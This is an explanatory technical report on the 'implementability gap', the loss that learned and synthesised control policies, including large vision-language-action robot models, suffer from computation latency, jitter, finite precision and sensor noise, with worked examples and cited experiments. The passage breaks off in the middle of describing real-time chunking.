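# Why AI policies that succeed in ideal tests can fail on limited compute and noisy sensors

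## What ideal tests assume and what deployment provides

In artificial intelligence and control engineering, a policy is a rule that maps what an agent observes and remembers to its next action. The agent may be a walking robot, a drone, a factory controller or a program that plays a video game. Engineers usually judge a policy before they install it, either by averaging its score over many simulated runs or by proving that it can never break a stated constraint. They then install it on a machine that takes time to compute, stores numbers with limited precision and has sensors that make mistakes. Often the same policy scores lower there, or the proof no longer applies.

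### Policies and the models behind them

Most research on policies describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, define it by five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition distribution p(s′ | s, a), which gives the chance of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the present state and action carry all the information there is about what comes next. Time runs in steps. At each step the policy receives the state and returns an action, and its quality is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, usually with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

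J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A robot seldom observes the full state. A single camera frame, for example, shows where a ball is but not how fast it is moving. The partially observable version of the MDP, the POMDP, therefore adds a set of possible observations and a sensor model that produces an observation from the state. The policy must then act on the history of observations and actions, or on a belief, which is a probability distribution over states that the agent updates from that history. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a POMDP reduces to an MDP when the sensors report the full state without noise. Simulators can provide such noise-free readings of the full state.

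Policies are either learned or synthesised. A learned policy, usually a neural network, is trained on data or by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and the evidence for it is statistical, based on good average scores. For a synthesised controller, an algorithm uses a formal model and a specification to compute a policy that is correct by construction in that model.

Larsen and Zimmermann (2025), in *You May Delay, but Time Will Not*, illustrate synthesis with a LEGO production line. A box rides a conveyor belt through four stations and stays at each for between 8 and 10 seconds. The controller must kick the box off the belt while it is at the fourth station, the piston. Larsen and Zimmermann treat this as a timed game in which an opponent chooses exactly when the box moves between stations, within those limits. A correct controller is a strategy that wins against every such opponent.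 If kicks take effect at once, the problem is easy because the controller can kick the box when it reaches the piston. This strategy is proven to work for every possible timing, which no number of test runs could establish.

### Four things the ideal test takes for granted

**Ideal tests assume that the world stands still while the agent computes.** An MDP doesn't model the time an agent takes to choose an action. Ramstedt and Pal call the usual arrangement turn-based, since the agent and its environment take turns and each waits for the other to finish. This describes chess well, but common software applies it to other tasks too. Libraries such as OpenAI Gym accept an action and return the next state immediately, as *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018) notes. *Setting up a Reinforcement Learning Task with a Real-World Robot* (2018) breaks a typical simulated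 experiment into six computational steps, and simulated time advances during only one of them. On a physical robot, time passes during all six, so the agent always acts on old information.

The control period (also called "interaction time" or "action cycle time") is the fixed time between two successive actions, for example 20 milliseconds at 50 Hz. Latency is how old an observation is when the action computed from it is ready. The delay d is the latency counted in control periods, so 60 milliseconds of latency at 50 Hz gives d = 3. Jitter is the variation in latency from one step to the next. Unlike a turn-based test, a real-time system also needs a rule for when no action is ready, and *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (2024) proposes a preset default behaviour as the most general solution.

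Ideal tests pause the environment while the agent computes, so a slower method that chooses better actions always wins. In *Finding the Time to Think*, Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) quantify the trade-off between move quality and delay for agents that use Monte Carlo tree search, which improves a move by simulating many continuations of the game. On an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, 32 simulations took about one frame at nine frames per second. A search of 128 simulations finds better moves but takes four frames, so in Pac-Man its move arrives three frames later than the shorter search's, after the ghosts have moved. Muppidi and colleagues conclude that the agent is now a procedure that runs in time rather than a function from states to actions.

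Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which predates deep learning, separates the agent function, an abstract mapping from what the agent has perceived to what it does, from the program that implements it on a given machine. Its example is a chess program that will choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so. Time limits are far shorter in the control of particle accelerators. *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware* (2024) reports that adding ordinary computing power may not be enough there, because moving the data and evaluating the agent already take too long. Designers may have to turn to FPGAs, chips whose circuits they configure for one job.

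**Ideal settings assume exact arithmetic.** Proofs about controllers generally use real numbers, while the deployed program uses floating-point numbers and rounds at nearly every operation. Aljalbout and colleagues note that the finite resolution of motor drivers also quantises commands and creates dead zones near zero, where a small command produces no motion. Timing is also limited, since a strategy for a timed game may require an action at an exact real-valued time, but a digital clock advances in discrete steps.

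**In ideal tests, the agent receives the true state or a clean image of it.** Aljalbout and colleagues report that many simulators add sensor noise using a simple Gaussian model with fixed variance. Real noise depends on the state, motion, temperature and lighting, and is correlated over time. Depth camera measurements, for instance, become less certain with range, and data is lost at the edges of objects. Correlation matters because averaging ten readings removes most of an error that varies independently between readings, but none of an error that repeats in all ten.

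Whether a test score can reflect these problems also depends on whether the test is closed-loop, meaning that the policy's actions change what it observes next. In an open-loop test, an engineer might replay recorded camera images and compare the policy's steering with what the human driver did. An answer that took half a second then scores the same as one that took five milliseconds. A simulator closes the loop, but its scores are evidence about real-time behaviour only if the simulated clock keeps running while the policy computes each action.

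### The implementability gap

For performance, the loss has a simple definition. Take one policy π, one task and one physical world, and compute the expected return twice:

implementability gap = J_ideal(π) − J_real(π)

J_ideal is the policy's return with instant computation, exact arithmetic and clean, complete observations. J_real is its return with the timing, arithmetic, compute and sensing of the deployed system. A positive difference, J_ideal − J_real, means the policy earns a lower return in deployment.

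Guarantees need a separate definition of the gap, because a theorem has no average. Here the gap is a property that was proved for the model but fails in the implementation. The conveyor belt shows how abruptly this can happen. In Larsen and Zimmermann's delayed version of the game, a kick takes effect either 13 or 22 seconds after the controller issues it. Kicking when the box arrives at the piston now fails every time, because the box leaves the piston within 10 seconds. The original proof is still correct, but it assumes that kicks are instant.

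The controller can fix this case by issuing the 22-second kick when the box enters the second station. The box is certain to be at the piston between 20 and 24 seconds later, so the kick hits it. But if the stay at each station can vary between 6 and 10 seconds instead of 8 and 10, Larsen and Zimmermann find that no winning strategy exists. Counting from arrival at the second station, the slowest box reaches the piston only after 20 seconds and the fastest has left it after 18, so no moment is safe for all boxes. Counting from arrival at the third station, the safe moments lie between 10 and 12 seconds, too early for a 13-second kick. The controller might still kick most boxes correctly, but it can't guarantee this for all of them.

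This report uses "implementability gap" only in the sense just given, and the term is not standard in machine learning. The word "implementability" is already used in the theory of timed systems, where *A Zone-Based Algorithm for Timed Parity Games* (2025) traces it to De Wulf and colleagues. They relaxed the usual requirement that a controller react as soon as possible. Hardware with digital clocks can meet their "Almost ASAP" version.

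Roboticists have a better-known and broader term, the reality gap. Aljalbout and colleagues use it for every difference between the simulated and the real environment, and they call the resulting difference in one policy's score, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, the performance gap. Their list of causes overlaps with the one above, since it includes sensor noise, communication delays and control loops that run at different rates in simulation and on the robot. It also includes many errors in the simulated physics. Simulators treat flexible parts as rigid, simplify friction and contact, and leave out the battery, whose falling voltage reduces the torque a motor can deliver. A faster processor fixes none of these physics errors. Conversely, a policy trained entirely on recordings from real robots involves no simulator but can still run late.

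So a drop in score between simulator and robot combines the effects of the two gaps. To find out how much of the drop a faster chip or a better sensor would recover, engineers have to change one condition at a time.

The definition holds the policy fixed, so it also doesn't measure what training could have achieved. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) instead compares different policies. Its policy-class gap is between the best policy the agent can represent and the best policy that sees everything, and its learning gap is between the policy that training produces and the best representable one. The learning gap is larger in the cases the paper solves in closed form. Ramstedt and Pal trained Soft Actor-Critic, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, separately on turn-based and real-time versions of the same tasks, and it did worse in real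 time. This suggests that delay can hurt performance, but the result combines the effect of acting late with the difficulty of learning under delay, so it doesn't measure the gap of any one policy.

### Noise and delay in a worked example

A small example shows how losses from sensor error and delay combine. A signal has two values and flips between them with probability p at each step. A sensor reads the signal and is wrong with probability q. The agent must output the signal's current value, and its policy is to repeat its newest reading, which is d steps old.

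Write the two values as +1 and −1. Over one step the signal keeps its sign with probability 1 − p and changes it with probability p, so the correlation between neighbouring values is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. Over d independent steps the correlation is (1 − 2p)ᵈ. By the same reasoning the correlation between a reading and the value it reports is 1 − 2q. Sensor errors are independent of flips, so the correlations multiply, and an answer with correlation c to the truth is right with probability (1 + c)/2:

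P(right) = (1 + (1 − 2q)(1 − 2p)ᵈ) / 2

With p = 0.1 the formula gives these success rates:

| Delay d | Perfect sensor (q = 0) | Noisy sensor (q = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Taking the success rate as J, the gap at d = 3 with the noisy sensor is about 0.30. Noise alone would lower the success rate by 0.10 and delay alone by about 0.24, which add up to more than the gap. Noise and delay each scale down the advantage over a coin toss, so their effects multiply. Noise leaves 80% of that advantage, three steps of delay leave about 51%, and both together leave about 41%. The value of fixing one problem therefore depends on whether the other has been fixed. Replacing the noisy sensor raises the success rate by ten percentage points if the system has no delay, but only about five if d = 3.

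A faster control loop does not help by itself, because the agent's accuracy depends on how much the world changes during the latency. Suppose the control period is 20 milliseconds, so that d = 3 means 60 milliseconds, and the engineer doubles the rate to 100 Hz without shortening the computation. The delay is now six periods. The signal is less likely to flip in each period (p is about 0.053), the product comes out the same, and the agent is still right 70% of the time.

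Could the agent do better by remembering earlier readings? At these particular values it could not. Ordentlich and Weissman (2006), in *On the optimality of symbol-by-symbol filtering and denoising*, studied when an estimator needs only the current reading. For a signal of this kind, in the form that *Scanning and Sequential Decision Making for Multi-Dimensional Data* (2007) quotes, the newest reading alone is optimal exactly when

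q ≤ ½ (1 − √(1 − 4p))

for p up to ¼, and always for p between ¼ and ½. With p = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.113, and q = 0.1 lies just under it. The reason is that the signal flips as often as the sensor errs. Even if the agent knew the previous value for certain, a new reading that disagreed with it would be as likely to report a real flip as to be a mistake, and with less than certain knowledge the new reading is the better bet. Delay does not alter this. It lowers the agent's confidence in both values towards one half without changing which of them is more likely.

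Memory helps when the signal changes slowly enough, exactly when p < q(1 − q), which is 0.09 for this sensor. With p = 0.01 and d = 3, repeating the newest reading is right about 88% of the time, and a majority vote over the three newest readings is right about 94% of the time. The ceiling at that delay is 97%, which a perfect sensor would reach. Memory therefore recovers more than half of the accuracy lost to noise, but it can't recover the accuracy lost to delay, because old readings contain no trace of the flips that came after them.

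The example is easier than most control problems in one respect, because the agent's answer has no effect on the signal. A wrong answer therefore affects only one step. When a robot is balancing, though, a late correction lets it tip further, and the next correction has to start from a worse position.

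## How latency changes the decision problem

A policy that runs late acts on old information and must choose each new action before it has observed the effects of its most recent ones. A robot, for example, will carry out every command already sent to its motors before a new one takes effect.

### The delayed decision process

A robot in a corridor can move one cell forward or stay put at each step. It has to stop at cell 10, and each command takes effect three steps after the robot chooses it. The robot is now at cell 7. If the three commands still waiting are all "forward", it will reach cell 10 anyway and should now choose "stay". If all three are "stay", it should choose "forward". Its position is the same in both cases, so no rule based only on position can be right in both.

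The solution is to make the waiting commands part of the state. El Asri, Laiche and colleagues (2025), in *RT-HCP*, trace the idea to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, who introduced delayed MDPs in 2003 and enlarged the state to restore the Markov property. For a constant delay of d steps, the enlarged state is

x = (s, a₁, a₂, …, a_d)

where s is the last observed state and a₁ is the oldest pending action. Suppose the agent now chooses a new action a. The world applies a₁ and moves to a state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a₁), the other pending actions each move up one place, and a joins the end of the queue:

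x′ = (s′, a₂, …, a_d, a)

The chance of each x′ depends only on x and a, so the problem is an ordinary MDP again and the usual methods apply. The same construction works for a slow sensor, except that s is the state from d steps ago and the queue holds the d actions the agent has taken since.

The drawback is that the number of states grows from |S| to |S|·|A|ᵈ for a delay of d steps. With 100 states and 4 actions, a delay of three steps gives 100 × 4³ = 6,400 enlarged states, and a delay of ten steps gives about 105 million. A method that stores a value for every state soon becomes impractical.

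A neural network can take the pending actions as extra inputs, and the number of these inputs grows only in proportion to d. For example, the simulated humanoid in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) has 67 numbers in its observation and 21 in its action, so three pending actions would add 63 inputs and twenty would add 420. The network would still have to learn what each combination of pending actions does to the body.

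### Predictable and unpredictable worlds

With the enlarged state, an agent can estimate what state the world will be in when its new action takes effect. If the world is deterministic and the agent has an exact model of it, the estimate is perfect. The agent uses the model to apply a₁ to s, then a₂ to the result, and so on to the end of the queue. It then chooses the action an undelayed policy would choose in the final state. In this case, delay reduces its performance only during the first d steps, before any of its own actions take effect.

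In a random world the agent can only work out a distribution over possible states, which usually spreads with every step. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* derives a lower bound on the loss in the worst case. Let p be the chance of the most likely next state, taken at the state and action where that chance is smallest. The loss per action then grows at least in proportion to 1 − pᵈ:

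| Chance p of the most likely next state | d = 1 | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (deterministic) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.999 |

These numbers show how the bound scales, not what share of its score an agent will lose. Randomness matters only if it affects the reward, so clouds drifting unpredictably behind a racetrack don't hurt a driver's performance. The paper's tests on Atari video games are consistent with this. In Boxing, where the opponent moves very randomly, agents had great difficulty maintaining human-level play under delay. In Krull, which is more predictable, agents beat human scores even with a significant delay.

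An inaccurate model has much the same effect as randomness in the environment. Suppose each step adds 1 mm of error to the model's prediction and, as can happen with an unstable machine, magnifies the existing error by 20%. The prediction can be off by 3.6 mm after three steps and by 26 mm after ten.

### Computing while the world moves

In Ramstedt and Pal's real-time formulation, the agent has exactly one step in which to compute each action. The system's state is the pair (s, a), where a is the action now being carried out. During the step, the world uses a to move to s′ while the agent uses s and a to choose its next action a′:

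κ(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · π(a′ | s, a)

Here κ is the probability of the next pair (s′, a′). It is a simple product because the agent chooses a′ before seeing s′. This is mathematically the same as a constant delay of d = 1, but delayed MDPs usually describe a slow sensor or communication link, whereas here the delay is the agent's own computing time, which its designer can change.

A policy that takes longer than one step to compute an action doesn't fit this formulation unless the designer splits it into stages that each take less than a step. Finishing early doesn't help, because the action still waits for the next step. The step should therefore match the computing time, so that each computation starts as soon as the last one ends.

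The formulation also suggests why Soft Actor-Critic did worse in real time. The algorithm learns an action value, which is the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state. In the real-time version, a newly chosen action takes effect one step later, so it changes neither the current reward nor the next state. The algorithm therefore needs two updates to learn what it learns from one in the standard version.

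Ramstedt and Pal's alternative, Real-Time Actor-Critic, learns the value of the pair (s, a) instead. Its update rule already includes the fact that the chosen action becomes the next pending one, so the algorithm doesn't have to learn this from data. On real-time versions of simulated locomotion tasks, it learned much faster than Soft Actor-Critic and reached higher returns. In four of six tasks, it also beat Soft Actor-Critic running without delay. Some of the loss from delay therefore seems to come from the learning rule and to be recoverable. How much is unclear, because the new algorithm also merges the policy and value networks, which Ramstedt and Pal suspect explains the wins over undelayed Soft Actor-Critic.

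### How much delay a feedback loop tolerates

Control engineers have a much older measure of tolerance to delay. A feedback loop measures an error and sends a correction against it. If the error is a sine wave with a frequency of ω radians per second, a delay of T seconds doesn't change the size of the correction but makes it lag by ωT radians. If the total extra lag around the loop reaches π radians (180 degrees), the correction reinforces the error.

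The critical point is the crossover frequency, at which a wave comes back around the loop at its original size. The phase margin is how much more lag the loop can take at that frequency before it reaches 180 degrees. The longest delay the loop can tolerate follows directly:

delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency

A phase margin of 45 degrees is 0.785 radians. Dividing that by a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second gives a delay margin of about 79 ms, just under four control periods at 50 Hz. A loop with the same phase margin that reacts twice as fast, at 20 radians per second, tolerates only 39 ms of delay.

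Performance suffers well before the loop becomes unstable. Consider a loop that corrects an error x at a speed proportional to its last measurement:

dx/dt = −10 · x(t − T)

The feedback loop has a phase margin of 90 degrees and a delay margin of 157 ms, but the error starts to overshoot zero and oscillate once the delay T exceeds about 37 ms.

Delay can destabilise this loop even though nothing in it is random, because the controller ignores its own pending corrections. The corridor robot makes the same mistake if it keeps sending "forward" because it still sees itself at cell 7. A controller with a good model could account for the pending corrections and avoid the oscillation, so this example is consistent with the earlier argument about deterministic worlds.

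The formula holds for linear loops with a constant delay, but a neural network policy has no single crossover frequency. An engineer can approximate the policy with a linear controller near one operating point, such as a robot standing upright, though the resulting margin applies only to small movements around that point.

### Jitter, missed deadlines and low throughput

Real systems have several timing problems besides constant latency, and each has a different effect on what the motors receive. The examples below assume a control period of 20 ms.

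| Problem | Example | What the motors receive |
|---|---|---|
| Constant latency | Every action takes 60 ms | A new action each period, always three periods old |
| Jitter | Actions take between 20 and 60 ms | Actions between one and three periods old |
| Missed deadline | One computation overruns | A default action, or the previous action again |
| Low throughput | The processor finishes one action every 100 ms | The same action for five periods |

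Latency and throughput can vary separately. A system that takes 60 ms to compute an action can still deliver one every 20 ms if it runs three computations at once. But low throughput also adds some delay. If the motors hold each action for 100 ms, it has been in effect for 50 ms on average, which acts roughly like 50 ms of extra latency in a feedback loop. The loop with the 79 ms margin would have only about 29 ms left for sensing and computing.

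Jitter makes the enlarged state harder to use because the number of pending actions is no longer fixed. The agent needs a queue long enough for the longest possible delay, and it also needs the value of the current delay.

The average rate of missed deadlines can be misleading. At 50 Hz, missing 2% of deadlines could mean one miss every second or a complete loss of control for one second in every fifty. If a balancing robot's lean doubles every 100 ms without correction, one missed period increases the lean by about 15%. A full second would multiply it by about 1,000, so the robot would fall long before the second was over.

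Engineers therefore use "weakly hard" limits, which allow at most m missed deadlines in any K consecutive periods. A limit of at most one miss in any 50 periods allows the evenly spaced misses but rules out the one-second loss of control. A hard limit allows no misses, so the designer has to buy a processor fast enough for the slowest possible computation. A weakly hard limit permits a cheaper processor, and the engineer can check that the loop stays stable under every pattern of misses the limit allows. Someone still has to guarantee that the computer keeps to the limit. A log with no violations is weaker evidence than such a guarantee, particularly if other programs share the processor.

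### Tests on learned policies

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested latency and throughput separately in their simulated benchmark, the real-world RL suite. To imitate latency, they put a buffer between the agent and the environment that delayed each action by up to 20 steps. To imitate low throughput, they made the agent repeat each action for a fixed number of steps. They trained D4PG and DMPO, two leading algorithms at the time, for 30,000 episodes with five random seeds on each of four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged, four-legged and humanoid body.

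Returns fell as the delay grew, and delaying observations lowered them about as much as delaying actions. Delaying the reward had much less effect, and returns dropped significantly only when that delay approached 100 steps. This makes sense because a late reward slows learning but leaves the agent's information about the world up to date.

A task's size was a poor predictor of how much low throughput hurt performance. The four-legged body has more observations and actions than the cart or the two-legged walker, but its performance fell less when actions were repeated. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to its natural stability, since a body on four legs tends to stay upright between commands. The agents in these tests were trained and evaluated under the same delay, so the results don't measure the implementability gap of any one policy.

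A more recent robot experiment did slow down a trained policy. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to insert pegs, screw in table legs and assemble drawers, then ran them on a real robot arm with three cameras. The policy chose a small gripper movement ten times a second, and a simpler controller converted those choices into motor torques at 500 Hz. At normal speed, the arm succeeded in 85% of peg insertion trials.

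The total latency was about 40 ms: 30 ms for the cameras and their connection, 5 ms for processing and 5 ms for the neural network. A faster graphics card could therefore have saved very little. The motion was smooth at this latency, although the training had not included random variation in latency. When Yin and colleagues artificially raised the inference latency to 60 ms, the robot's movements became jerky and performance fell substantially, though they give no success rate for the slower runs.

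It is also unclear how late the actions were. If the 60 ms replaced the network's usual 5 ms, the total latency was about 95 ms. If 60 ms was the total latency, the increase was only 20 ms. Either way, the latency stayed below the 100 ms control period, so a model that counts delay in whole steps would treat the smooth and jerky runs as the same case, d = 1.

### Training with random or measured delays

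Engineers can prepare a policy for uncertain timing by training it with random delays. This is a form of domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions. *Sim2Real Transfer for Deep Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic State Transition Delays* (Sandha, Garcia and colleagues, 2020) compared this approach with one where the policy also receives measurements of its own timing.

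Timing varied in measurements on real hardware. On one accelerator chip, a small network's latency rose from about 2 ms to 16 ms when other networks were running too. On a 1/18-scale self-driving car, the policy took 15 to 20 ms on the graphics processor and up to 34 ms on the main processor. The car's camera was set to 30 images a second, or one every 33 ms, but the actual interval ranged from 20 to 45 ms.

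They then trained driving policies in a simulator with latencies between 10 and 120 ms. Half the policies received only camera images. The other half also received two numbers, the current latency and the time between images. With three trained policies of each kind, the real car made 24 attempts to complete a lap at each of three latencies:

| Latency | Laps completed with measured timing | Laps completed with random delays only |
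|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | 20 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| 60 ms | 17 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| 100 ms | 13 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

In the simulator, the policies given their measured latency slowed from an average of 1.50 metres per second at 20 ms to 1.40 at 100 ms, mostly in the curves. The policies without that measurement averaged about 1.45 at every latency. This suggests that measured timing helps because it lets a policy slow down when its information is old, instead of using one way of driving for both short and long delays.

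The advantage was six laps out of 24 at each of the two longer latencies, but its true size is uncertain because there were only three trained policies of each kind. Even with measured timing, almost half the attempts failed at 100 ms. The two extra numbers give the policy the age of its image, but not the steering commands it has sent since the camera took that image.

Designers can also remove jitter by making every action wait for the slowest case. Sandha and colleagues cite a drone controller that used a fixed interval of 2 ms although its network needed only 0.8 ms. The delay is then constant, which makes it easier to learn, but every action is delayed as long as the slowest one.

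### Predicting the present state

Some planners take several control periods to choose an action, which leaves the motors without new commands. El Asri and colleagues address this by planning several actions at a time, in shorter versions of the action chunks that large robot models use. Suppose each plan contains two actions and the control period is 20 ms. While the motors carry out the current two actions, the computer uses those actions and the latest observation to predict the state 40 ms ahead. It then plans the next two actions from that predicted state, and they are ready when the current plan ends.

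The method depends on accurate predictions. El Asri and colleagues' controller, RT-HCP, starts with the machine's physical equations and adds a small neural network to correct for effects the equations omit, such as friction and the pull of a cable. It also learns a policy that suggests promising actions, so the planner can search fewer candidates.

They tested the controller on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to swing a hanging rod upright and balance it there. They compared it with three other methods after 200,000 training steps, a little over an hour of motion. TD3 uses a learned policy without planning, PETS plans with a learned model, and TD-MPC combines a learned model with a learned policy.

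| Method | Computing time | Minimum actions per plan | Average time to swing up | Arm's distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 16 ms | 1 | 2.45 s | 1.06 rad |
| RT-HCP | 36 ms | 2 | 1.67 s | 0.53 rad |
| TD-MPC | 47 ms | 3 | 2.28 s | 0.83 rad |
| PETS | 156 ms | 8 | never succeeded | – |

PETS predicted the pendulum's motion more accurately than TD-MPC did, yet it never got the rod upright. El Asri and colleagues blame its long computing time, which forced it to carry out at least eight actions, or 160 ms of motion, before it could switch to a new plan. This explanation is plausible for an unstable machine, but the methods also differ in their models and in how far ahead they plan. Each result comes from a single training run, and the swing-up times varied widely between trials.

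TD3 computed fastest but needed 160,000 steps to reach the reward level at which it completed the task. RT-HCP was somewhat slower but needed only 60,000 steps, so it did better with a limited training budget on a real machine.

All four methods received the pendulum's angles and speeds directly. Predicting 40 ms ahead from camera images would be harder, because the controller would first have to estimate the angles and speeds.

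### Running several computations at once

A slow network can still supply an action in every control period if several copies of it run in parallel with staggered starting times. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* shows what this can and can't fix by dividing the loss in real time into three parts. The first comes from learning and exploration, which also reduce reward in turn-based tasks. The second comes from inaction, when a default behaviour runs because no action is ready. The third comes from delay and contains the factor 1 − pᵈ given earlier.

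If a network takes 100 ms to compute each action in a game running at 60 frames a second, a single copy supplies an action for one frame in six and leaves the other five to the default behaviour. More training doesn't remove the loss from this inaction. Running six copies that start one frame apart does, because together they supply an action for every frame. There is still a loss from delay, since each action is based on the game as it was 100 ms earlier.

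The copies have to stay evenly spaced. If all six started together, they would finish together and five of the actions would be wasted. The paper gives two ways to maintain the spacing. One makes every copy wait as long as the slowest computation seen so far, which gives regular actions but needs more processors. The other spaces the copies by their average computing time, which needs fewer processors but makes the intervals between actions irregular and the task harder to learn.

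The difference was large in a real-time version of Tetris, where pieces keep falling while the agent computes. When only one copy of the network ran at a time, networks of a million parameters or more did no better than random play. With staggered copies, even networks of about a billion parameters earned much higher scores. Large networks can therefore act often enough to play, but these results don't show that their size made them play better. Million-parameter networks trained with the same delays as the larger ones had similar initial results.

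Staggering also makes it impossible to add the pending actions to the network's input, because when one copy starts computing, the other copies are still computing the actions that will come before its own. The network therefore has to choose an action based on the old observation, without information about what the agent will do in the meantime.

The number of copies grows in proportion to the computing time, so slower computations need more hardware. In these experiments each copy had its own processor core, and the largest networks needed several machines. Copies that share one graphics processor would compete for its memory and slow each other down, a trade-off the paper leaves to future work. El Asri and colleagues consider this a particular problem for robots, which have small onboard computers. Their own method runs only one computation at a time.

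## Running large robot models without pausing the robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Most VLAs take longer to run than one control period, the time between one action and the next. Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, give the example of π0, a three-billion-parameter VLA from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It is meant to control robots at 50 Hz, or one action every 20 ms. An RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, needs 46 ms just to process π0's inputs, before it starts computing the actions. Storing the model's numbers with fewer bits can shorten this time, but if one pass through the network still takes longer than a control period, the robot needs something to do while the model runs.

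### Action chunks and their timing

The usual solution is for each run of the model to produce an action chunk, which is a sequence of future actions. The length of the chunk, H, is called the prediction horizon. The robot normally executes only the first s actions before it switches to a newer chunk, and s is called the execution horizon. In Black and colleagues' robot experiments, H was 50 and s was usually 25, so the robot used about half of each one-second chunk.

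Most studies of action chunks round the delay d down to a whole number of control periods:

d = ⌊latency / control period⌋

In *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Agouzoul (2026) calculates d for π0 on different hardware. On a Jetson Thor, a computer small enough to fit inside a robot, the estimated latency is 52.6 ms. Dividing that by 20 ms gives 2.63, which rounds down to d = 2. With a slow cloud server and a 4G connection, the estimate is 273.4 ms, so d = 13.

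| Where π0 runs | Estimated latency | Delay d at 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| B100 data-centre processor, no network | 3.2 ms | 0 |
| B100 over 5G | 27.8 ms | 1 |
| RTX 4090, no network | 31.1 ms | 1 |
| Jetson Thor on the robot | 52.6 ms | 2 |
| B100 over 4G | 73.0 ms | 3 |
| B100 in a slow cloud, over 4G | 273.4 ms | 13 |

These latencies are calculated from what the hardware could achieve, and real systems can be slower. Black and colleagues ran π0.5, a successor to π0, on an RTX 4090 and measured 76 ms, which gave a delay of three periods. In *VLASH*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the same model on the same card in 32 ms, which gave a delay of one period, but they used optimised software and only one camera image.

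Rounding down is correct if the robot takes each observation when it sends an action. On the Jetson Thor, the next two actions are due 20 and 40 ms later, before the new chunk is ready. The third, due at 60 ms, can come from the new chunk. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) adds one to the rounded number, so its definition would give d = 3 on the same hardware.

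While the model computes, the robot keeps executing the old chunk. By the time the new chunk arrives, its first d actions are out of date, so the robot starts with the one after them. The old chunk must therefore have at least d actions left when the computation starts, so s can't exceed H − d. If the computer can run only one model computation at a time, s must also be at least d. A 50-action chunk can satisfy both conditions for delays of up to 25 periods, or half a second at 50 Hz.

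Chunks keep the motors supplied with actions, but they make the robot act on older information than latency alone would. With d = 6 and s = 25, the first action the robot takes from a chunk is based on an observation 120 ms old, and the last on one 600 ms old.

### Why pausing and switching both fail

The simplest way to use chunks is to let the robot finish one, stop, and wait for the next. Many VLA projects do this. The pauses waste time and change how the robot moves. The people who demonstrated the task didn't stop every half second, so the model has to continue from a kind of motion that wasn't in its training data. In tasks where the policy sets forces instead of positions, the robot can't simply hold still while it waits.

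A robot that pauses is also slow to react. Suppose a ball starts rolling just after the camera takes an image. The model takes time L to compute a chunk of actions from the old image, the robot takes time D to execute it, and the model takes another L to respond to the ball, so the reaction can take up to D + 2L. If the model computes continuously while the robot moves, the worst case is 2L. Tang and colleagues calculate worst cases of 546 ms and 46 ms, respectively, for π0.5 on an H100 processor.

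Most of this difference comes from the 500 ms the robot spends on 25 actions. If it paused after every five actions, the worst case would be about 146 ms, but the robot would stop five times as often. The calculation leaves out camera, network and motor delays.

The robot can instead compute the next chunk in the background and switch to it as soon as it is ready, but the two chunks may contain different plans. In Black and colleagues' example, the old chunk moves the robot's hand over an obstacle, while the new one moves it underneath. Suppose the hand is 5 cm above the middle of the obstacle when the new chunk arrives, and the new plan has it 5 cm below. Moving 10 cm in one 20 ms control period would require a speed of 5 metres per second.

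Averaging the two plans doesn't help, because a path halfway between going over an obstacle and going under it hits the obstacle. Black and colleagues found that averaging did poorly in simulation even without delay. On their real robots, an extra 100 ms of latency made the averaged motion oscillate so strongly that it triggered the robot's protective stop.

### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' solution, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. They adapted it from inpainting, in which an image generator fills in a missing part of a picture so that it matches the rest. The algorithm works as follows:

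1. In every control period, the controller takes the next action from the current chunk and stores the newest observation.
2. Once the robot has executed a minimum number of actions (25 in the real experiments), a background process collects the remaining H − s actions of the current chunk.
3. It estimates the next delay d as the longest of the last ten delays.
4. It generates a new chunk from the newest observation, guiding the first d actions towards those the robot will execute in the meantime.
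5. The robot switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, and the algorithm records the actual delay.

The fourth step uses the way these models generate actions. In flow matching, the model starts with a chunk A of random numbers and improves it in n small steps, while a variable τ rises from 0 to 1:

A ← A + (1/n) · v(A, o, τ)

Here o is the observation and v is the network's output, the direction in which to change the chunk. At each step the algorithm estimates what the finished chunk would be:

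Â = A + (1 − τ) · v(A, o, τ)

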